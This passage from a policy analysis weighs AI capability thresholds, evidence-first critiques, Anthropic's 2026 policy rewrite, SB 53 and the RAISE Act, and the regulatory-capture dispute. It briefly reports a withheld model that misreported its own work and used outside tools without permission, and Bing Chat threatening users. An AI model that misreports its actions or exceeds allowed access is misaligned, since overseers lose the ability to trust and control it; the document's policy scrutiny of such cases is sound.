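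*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects the main statements of the evidence-first view from this period. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons, and objected to the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". They accepted that the risks might justify precaution but thought the current evidence suggested otherwise. In his veto message, Newsom likewise asked for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

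Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further. He wanted the government to depart from existing rules only after people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems, and he thought discussion of that added risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. Taken literally, his position would delay even a cheap new reporting requirement until that risk was understood.

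*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, proposes a more moderate standard. It calls for strong evidence of risk for "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. This fits the calculation above, where the probability needed to justify a safeguard rises with its cost. The standard does not settle how much evidence SB 1047 needed, because people disagreed about how committal the bill was. Writing a safety plan costs a large company little, but a duty of care could make it hold back a valuable model.

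The same demand for evidence can be used against rules on everyday harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination. Critics who want laws to focus on discrimination rather than catastrophe can expect opponents to use this argument against them.

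### Why the evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample, so policymakers who require a high standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks.

Evidence about these dangers is limited partly because companies hold much of it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision has a milder version of this problem. The company withheld details of the threat models it had prioritized, to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but outsiders still cannot check an important part of the case for the decision.

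Another reason is that a system can work well right up to a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected warnings. They add that researchers study what they can measure. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly harmful statements about a group of people, but subtler biases remain and are harder to detect.

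This last point partly supports the critics of capability thresholds, because it may also explain why developers focus more on catastrophic risks, which they have tests for, than on slow social harms.

Casper and colleagues also cite the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries asked for more research to delay regulation. The paper prints three statements with the identifying words removed: a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the Lofgren letter, and a 1990 article against action on climate change. The statements are hard to tell apart. The doctor opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence".

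The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, and the paper raises the industry ties of several evidence-first scholars. But the resemblance does not show that demanding evidence is wrong for AI. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and found far more lung cancer among them than among nonsmokers, and the industry was casting doubt on those existing findings. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The tobacco precedent applies better to harms that already have victims, such as the cyberattacks of autumn 2026.

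Casper and colleagues' distinction between rules about substance and rules about process is more useful. Rules about substance limit what a developer may build or release, while rules about process govern how it works, for instance by requiring it to test models, keep records and disclose what it finds. Doubt about a danger is a reason to hesitate over a ban, but also a reason to require testing and disclosure, which can supply the missing evidence. They therefore think it is counterproductive to postpone transparency rules for not being evidence-based.

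The two papers agree more here than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain, however, that this proposal gave regulators no particular role in these measures and that its research milestones were too vague to guide anyone.

An if-then commitment combines a procedural rule, the duty to test for a dangerous ability, with a substantive one, the duty to hold a model back. A legislator could consistently accept fairly weak evidence as grounds for a legal duty to test and still demand strong evidence before the law forbids a release.

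### Which measures are extraordinary

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a finer scale for comparing measures. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They define such action by three marks:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm. This counts more heavily when a less restrictive alternative exists.
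- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They don't apply the marks one by one to if-then commitments, but doing so is easy.

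| Measure | Precautionary | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary threshold, such as Anthropic's in 2025 | Yes, since doubt alone can trigger it | Yes, though the company chose the burden; some legitimate customers share it | No, since it uses no government power |
| Disclosure law, such as California's SB 53 | Slightly; developers must publish a framework and comply with it, but they choose its contents | Slightly | No, since the legislature passed it |
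| Licensing rule, with government approval for each release | Yes | Yes, including everyone who would have used the model | Not if a legislature passes it and sets a fair procedure; yes if the executive imposes it alone |

Voluntary thresholds do poorly on two of the marks, but there is little reason to call them extraordinary, since a company may decide not to sell something for almost any reason. Kapoor and Narayanan put a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release relatively low on their scale, and thought that such testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Their objection has much more force against a licensing rule that uses the same threshold, because the government would then be stopping other companies on the basis of one company's guess about a probability.

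Amodei has proposed something like this. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that present an unacceptable risk to the public. He would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. His proposal avoids the third mark but keeps the first two. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. Even with a fair procedure, the officials running it would have no better estimate of *a* than anyone else.

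Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers would grow. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict models with public weights and perhaps even customers' access to the others. They recall that the United States once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In contrast, they note, Americans accepted more surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. They ask anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop, which is a fair thing to ask of a licensing proposal.

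The second mark fits some threats better than others. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model. But if a company's own agent breaks into a stranger's server without being asked, the company looks more like a carmaker whose brakes have failed, and requiring it to fix the problem before release is ordinary product safety. Thresholds for loss of control therefore place the burden on the right party, although they rest on a more speculative threat model than thresholds for misuse do.

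### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic said its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the tests alone were not a strong argument that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It continued to apply safeguards when it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

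In the field where developers had worked hardest on tests, the company with the longest experience could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold. Evidence-first critics could fairly say they had expected this. A threshold was supposed to turn a vague worry into a fact that people with different views could recognise.

Automated AI research presented the same problem. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for this ability, which was being able to replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. This time it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered some of what the threshold would have required, rather than treating the threshold as crossed because of the doubt. Two weeks later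 the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, which was doubling the pace of progress.

The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed a threshold because one of its models was about to reach it. But GovAI describes an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, since under the old policy this would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The more burdensome the required response, the more a company benefits from genuine uncertainty about whether its model has reached the threshold. GovAI counts this incentive among Anthropic's own reasons for the change, and notes that the company did not lower any protections already in place.

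Version 3 instead recommends that, at each threshold, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Developers still bear the burden of proof, but they are no longer expected to settle the matter with a test score. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. The February version, however, required the company to commission an outside review only for extremely capable models whose risk reports had significant redactions.

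The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds. Anthropic gave no reason, and GovAI supposes that the company thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In Amazon's trial of attack planning, radiological attacks were the only category in which AI materially helped novices. Uplift is only one part of a threat model, and a radiological attack may do too little damage to count as catastrophic. Even so, the rewrite dropped the category with the clearest experimental result while keeping biological weapons, for which the results are ambiguous.

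### The releases and training runs that companies held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

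OpenAI compared the model with the previous one and found that the new model behaved worse, so this decision required no forecast of catastrophe. Someone who rejects every catastrophic threat model could still want a company to withhold an agent that misreports its own work. Customers also lost little, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

Anthropic's delay was more clearly precautionary. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He called six weeks very substantial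 in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Anthropic has given investors some idea of the cost, though no total. Its stock-market prospectus had already disclosed what was apparently the same delay, of more than a month, to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported the company's warning that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier. Investors seemed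 untroubled. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that such precautions are ruinous.

The effect on timing may be very small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Lifland expects that keeping this up through a period of very rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only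 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would still work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

These estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress might accelerate. People who hold the normal-technology view would reject that model's assumptions. If the estimates are roughly right, though, the precautions of that autumn delayed benefits to the public only slightly and provided little protection. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*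 (Häggström, 2026). Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock calculate that even the 60-day wait he wants for the whole industry would add about four months.

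## Who chose the risks, and who gains from the choice

The charge that if-then commitments entrench the frontier developers' view of risk combines the claim that developers set the agenda for which risks count by publishing their frameworks first with the claim that the resulting rules protect large companies from competitors. Either claim could be true without the other. Companies might persuade governments to worry about pathogens without gaining from it, and a law that no company helped to write might still benefit the largest firms most.

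### From company policies to laws

The agenda claim is easiest to test by comparing the definitions in five documents, from Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 to New York's amended law in March 2026.

| Document | Who was behind it | How bad the harm must be | Dangers it singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | The company | "Large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model "directly caused" | Misuse, for example in weapons or cyberattacks; models acting on their own |
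| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments announced them; companies signed | "Severe" | Left largely to each company |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chairs and vice chairs who drafted the safety chapter | Systemic risks to public health, safety, security, rights or society | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
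| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State senator Scott Wiener, with three advocacy groups as sponsors | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; models evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | State lawmakers and Governor Kathy Hochul | Same as California | Same as California |

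Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that the words "directly caused" in Anthropic's definition exclude disasters that AI contributes to through a longer chain of events. Her examples include an arms race and misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. The definition also omits harm from several models that are each safe alone. She asked who has the authority to set the minimum death toll at 10,000 or 100,000, and warned that a company could argue for a higher minimum to escape stricter rules.

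At Seoul, the companies promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments*. But governments were already making their own list. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave building biological and chemical weapons as an example. Ministers may have taken that example from the companies, or both may have taken it from biosecurity experts, and the order of publication does not show which.

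The EU's drafters changed the list more. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter, with six vice chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). They kept the companies' use of frameworks, and each signatory must write one. But ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes two tiers of risk. The broad tier includes threats to fundamental rights and democratic processes. The narrow tier contains the four dangers in the table, which developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code therefore covers discrimination but ranks it lower, because it requires nothing further unless a developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk of its own model.

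Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of regulators adding a danger that a leading company had left out. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic's policy of March 2025 made no commitment about highly persuasive models because the company thought it did not yet understand the capability well enough. The EU's drafters included manipulation in their code anyway, and some developers followed, including OpenAI in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Another framework, from November 2025, uses the code's four categories as its own (copy in METR, 2025).

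California's legislators also departed from the companies' wording. Their damage threshold is at least a hundred times lower than Anthropic's was in 2023, and a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. But the words "single incident" still exclude harm that builds up slowly. The law disregards information only if people can find it somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too.

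The companies' influence is clearest in the form of the law. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature turned that practice into a duty. It decided which catastrophes count, but left each large developer to set its own thresholds for how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous.

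New York adds little independent evidence that the list is right, because it copied California's definition. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments replaced the state's own definition with California's. The two states now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

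### The harms that were left out

The best support for the agenda claim comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It summarises the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership. The report lists many risks, including scams, bias, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and market concentration in a few companies. The committee's analyst noted that some risks, including deepfakes, bias and job losses, had already affected people, but described widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of control as "less-established" and "more speculative". The bill covers these last two risks but not the ones that had already affected people.

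The committee justified its selection by marginal risk, the test recommended by a working group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. It argued that each danger in the bill had once required an expert. That is a fair reason to include those dangers, but it does not explain why the bill leaves out others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, for example, had found a considerable marginal risk from AI-made sexual images of real people. SB 53 does not cover such images because they do not kill or injure 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property in a single incident.

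Evidence alone does not explain which risks made the list. Defenders can argue that similar lists reflect shared evidence, which is convincing for cyberattacks and partly convincing for biology. But loss of control has the thinnest evidence of the major dangers and still appears in the company policies, the EU code and both state laws, while bias has a long record of victims and appears only in the code's broad tier. The drafters were also selecting for sudden and very large harm, much as OpenAI does in its criteria.

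The AI Futures Project responds differently, arguing that ordinary harms already get most of the attention. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. The group thinks the figure includes any bill that mentions AI, such as an education budget with a little money for AI lessons. It adds that the overwhelming majority of the bills deal with ordinary concerns, especially bias, privacy and child pornography, and that as of mid-2025 no state had passed a law against catastrophic misalignment.

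The group published no tally to support "overwhelming majority", but other sources are consistent with it. When SB 53 went to the governor, the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* said California would become the first state to regulate catastrophic risk. New York also passed rules in 2025 on chatbots and on disclosing AI-generated media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The count of zero became outdated on September 29, 2025, when SB 53 became law, because the law covers models that evade their developers' control.

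So frontier developers do not set the whole agenda for AI law, but a narrower complaint remains. Under the two state laws, a developer must define thresholds for catastrophic risks and publish its assessments of them when it releases a model. The laws impose no such duty for other risks, such as biased hiring software, though other laws may cover those.

The AI Futures Project's figures on research are weaker. It says that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences, but doesn't show how it counted. It also thinks that Microsoft alone has more people working on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies combined have working on alignment and existential risk. Microsoft reported over 400 people in its "responsible AI" division in 2024. The AI Futures Project estimated 125 for all companies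 by taking a 2022 forecast of 500 alignment researchers worldwide by 2025 and assuming that a quarter would work for companies.

That estimate was rough when the group made it and is now too old to rely on. The ten-to-one ratio also leaves out research on AI-assisted pathogens and cyberattacks, which account for much of what capability thresholds cover. It is still plausible that more papers address ordinary harms, which undermines any claim that the field as a whole neglects them. But most of those papers don't affect whether a company delays a model.

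### Who has to comply

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. In the version at issue here, a large company supports costly rules because they will burden its smaller rivals more. Suppose complying costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 10 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $50 million, 1 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A law covering all three would favor the largest even if every requirement were sensible.

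SB 53 exempts most of the companies this argument is about. It applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an amount that few can afford. Of these, only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a framework. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic facts, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect the protections for whistleblowers. A startup that builds on someone else's model without training at this scale has none of these duties.

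The burden of complying looks modest, because the law sets no standard for the framework and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. Fixed costs could still hurt a company just above $500 million in revenue that competes with one a hundred times its size. Neither Anthropic's letter of support nor the trade groups' letter of objection, as printed by the committee, includes an estimate of compliance costs.

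MultiState explains that New York's final law uses California's test to decide which models it covers, replacing an earlier test based on whether the computing had cost over $100 million. The law exempts academic research and makes large developers pay for the state's oversight. The EU's rules apply more widely. Their default threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and it depends on computing power, so it could cover a developer with little revenue. If such rules do hurt smaller competitors, the effect is more likely to appear first in Europe.

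None of these rules bans publishing a model's weights in itself. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure weights, but only unreleased ones. The business groups still saw a problem for open models, and wanted the law to say that a developer has no obligations for a model that outsiders have substantially modified.

### Who campaigned for and against SB 53

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure the law's supporters with legal threats. If the law were a barrier that protected the leading companies, one would expect them to have supported it. The more than fifty other registered supporters included trade unions, parents' groups, the University of California and many AI safety organisations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill.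 The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

The business groups also wanted to amend the exemption for smaller developers. They argued that a small firm could build a dangerous model, gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size". Anthropic's letter praised the exemption and said that smaller companies should not carry unnecessary burdens. On this point, contrary to the usual story, the law's opponents wanted a change that would have burdened startups, and the company accused of capture argued against it.

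The objection has merit on safety grounds. The governor's working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small developers can build influential and risky models. The legislature decided not to burden smaller companies for now, but noted that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need another law.

Industry had more success in weakening the bill. The committee lists changes the bill's author made to answer opponents' concerns. He removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' assessments of their internal models out of public view. New York's negotiators also removed audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines. This too is a kind of capture, if the word applies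 at all, but the largest developers benefited from having fewer obligations, which did not harm their competitors.

### The quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known exchange about capture began with a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who published the text on October 13, 2025, as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark (2025) said that something complex was happening inside AI systems that nobody could fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his comparison of AI to "a real and mysterious creature". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

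David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, answered the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Anthropic Pushes Back After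 Criticism From White House Official*). He described the company's support for SB 53 as a practical step while Congress failed to act, and pointed to the $500 million threshold.

The threshold is a good answer to the complaint about startups, at least for this law. The rest of Sacks's charge also had weak factual support. SB 53 did not take effect until 2026, so it could hardly have been damaging startups in October 2025, except by making investors nervous about later laws. Three advocacy groups had sponsored it. And if the AI Futures Project is right that most state AI bills concern bias, privacy and child protection, Anthropic, which is known for warning about catastrophe, is unlikely to have caused the "frenzy". Amodei's reply could not settle whether Anthropic hoped to gain from people's fear.

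Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he saw a plan for the government to decide who could access very powerful AI, and called it "hubristic". (A DMV is the American office that issues driving licences.) Anthropic disputed the account of what Amodei had said.

By then, the charge of regulatory capture had a stronger basis. The law Anthropic supported in 2025 required disclosure, but Amodei has since called for the government to have the power to block releases and for a 60-day wait across the industry. A company with large revenues can survive that wait far more easily than a startup with one product and a few months of cash. Whether such a rule would protect Anthropic depends on exemptions that nobody has written. The charge is a reason to look closely at those exemptions, but it doesn't show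 that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

### Motives on every side

People who distrust Anthropic's motives have equal reason to examine those of its critics. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the evidence-first article of 2024, has seventeen authors. Casper and colleagues found that five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks, all firms that AI regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify those affiliations.

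This was a failure of disclosure, but it is a poor guide to what those authors would recommend. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five and a founder of World Labs, went on to co-lead Newsom's working group, and the article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, was also first author of the group's report. The group recommended more transparency and said that independent evaluation mattered. It also used the tobacco industry's concealment of its research as a warning, a comparison that Casper and colleagues had used against the evidence-first article. SB 53 grew out of that report, so scholars from the evidence-first side helped produce the law that Sacks's allies see as a product of fear.

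Sacks invests in a field where lighter rules would help many companies. The AI Futures Project, whose counts favour the defenders of catastrophic-risk rules, was a registered supporter of SB 53. None of this makes their claims false.

The profit motive can lead AI companies either to exaggerate danger or to play it down. Sacks thinks that Anthropic exaggerates danger to win regulation. Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that the leading companies have strong reasons to play it down, because an honest estimate would frighten investors and make politicians ask whether such companies should exist. Both incentives are real, so an observer who knows only that a company wants profit cannot tell which of its statements to discount.

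### The complaint that frameworks are too weak

Critics who fear catastrophe also object to letting companies choose the risks, but because they think companies understate them. Anthropic's first policy called the risk of misalignment "speculative" and argued only briefly that it was unlikely in the next generation of models. One critic at the time found this badly misleading. This counts against the view that developers' frameworks inflate speculative dangers, because a developer had used the sceptics' word to justify doing less.

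Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers outside the familiar categories. The scores involve judgment, and they measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practice.

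Collman and colleagues make a similar point about five frameworks from 2023 and 2025. The companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, but never estimate the total risk, which includes dangers they have not imagined. Collman and colleagues want the companies to estimate that total, even if the number is a guess, and to commit to stopping when the risk exceeds the benefit. They also noticed that Anthropic had deleted an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

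Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this criticism, but they would reject the proposed remedy, an estimate of total risk that includes unimagined dangers, because they want governments to ignore ungrounded probabilities of that kind. A developer can't satisfy both sets of critics by revising its framework, because one set wants it to put a figure on the unknown and the other thinks any such figure is meaningless.

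The laws share this weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The company may weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic made the opposite argument in its letter, saying that without the law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The law makes it harder for developers to stop publishing their commitments, but it does much less to prevent those commitments from becoming vaguer.

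### What entrenchment would look like

Good evidence for the claim about competitors would be smaller developers that gave up training large models, sold themselves to bigger ones or stopped publishing weights, and could trace the decision to the cost of complying. Successful lobbying by large companies to lower the $500 million threshold would be another sign. The closest example so far is the trade groups' failed attempt to replace the threshold with a test of model risk. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so any effect on the market has had little time to appear.

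SB 53 contains further evidence that the choice of risks could become hard to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to comply. The law requires no such review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms those developers must guard against.

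The reporting rules may reinforce this. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, which the law defines as deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model. The state will publish yearly summaries from 2027. Wrongful denials of benefits and biased hiring decisions will not appear in them, however many people they affect. After a few years, legislators could have an official record of incidents involving the listed dangers but no comparable record of other harms, and might take this as evidence that they listed the right dangers.

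The list of risks can still change. The drafters of the European code added manipulation, and at least two developers then wrote it into their frameworks. A harder test would be a proposal to require thresholds for a documented harm that builds slowly, such as discrimination. Developers and regulators might reject it after examining whether thresholds could work for such a harm, which would be ordinary policymaking. But if they rejected it because the harm was not already on the list, they would prove the critics right.

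## What the critics would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to limit, withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a ransomware attack, a fire or a faulty software update. Its managers do not need to predict which of these will happen, or whether an AI model will be involved.

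### Four ways to govern a new technology

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with three other approaches to emerging technologies. Two of these apply before any harm occurs. In risk analysis, regulators estimate a danger and set rules to match, and in precaution, they restrict the technology because of harm they anticipate. Liability applies afterwards, when courts make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Resilience spans both stages, because people prepare in advance to limit damage they may not be able to prevent.

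Marchant and Stevens think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, since the risks are hard to establish before people use a system. They think liability works better, but victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. An if-then commitment combines the two approaches they like least. Testing for a dangerous ability is risk analysis, and adding safeguards because the tests cannot rule out the danger is precaution.

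Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to be ready for shocks, meaning sudden changes that may or may not hurt anyone. For example, thieves might steal a model's weights, or a company might publish an open model that gives attackers new abilities. Developers use capability thresholds mainly to prevent such shocks. A government that relies on resilience assumes that some will happen anyway, and tries to make harm from them less likely and less severe.

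They sort the policies into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to make good policy and technical defences, through research funding, transparency requirements, expertise in government and international cooperation.
3. Preparing for AI risks in ways that help on any view of the future, such as early-warning systems, defences against known dangers, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
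4. Spreading AI and control over it widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three as "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. This is also a conditional promise, but they don't specify what evidence should trigger the change.

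Some policies, such as disease monitoring, can be worth having even if AI poses no risk. Karnofsky's figure for the output lost to Covid-19 was $13.8 trillion. Suppose that a natural pandemic as bad as that has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, and that better monitoring would cut the loss by 1 percent. The monitoring would then save an average of $1.38 billion a year. DNA screening is harder to justify this way because it does nothing against a natural outbreak. Its value depends on how likely a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident is.

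### Defences outside the model

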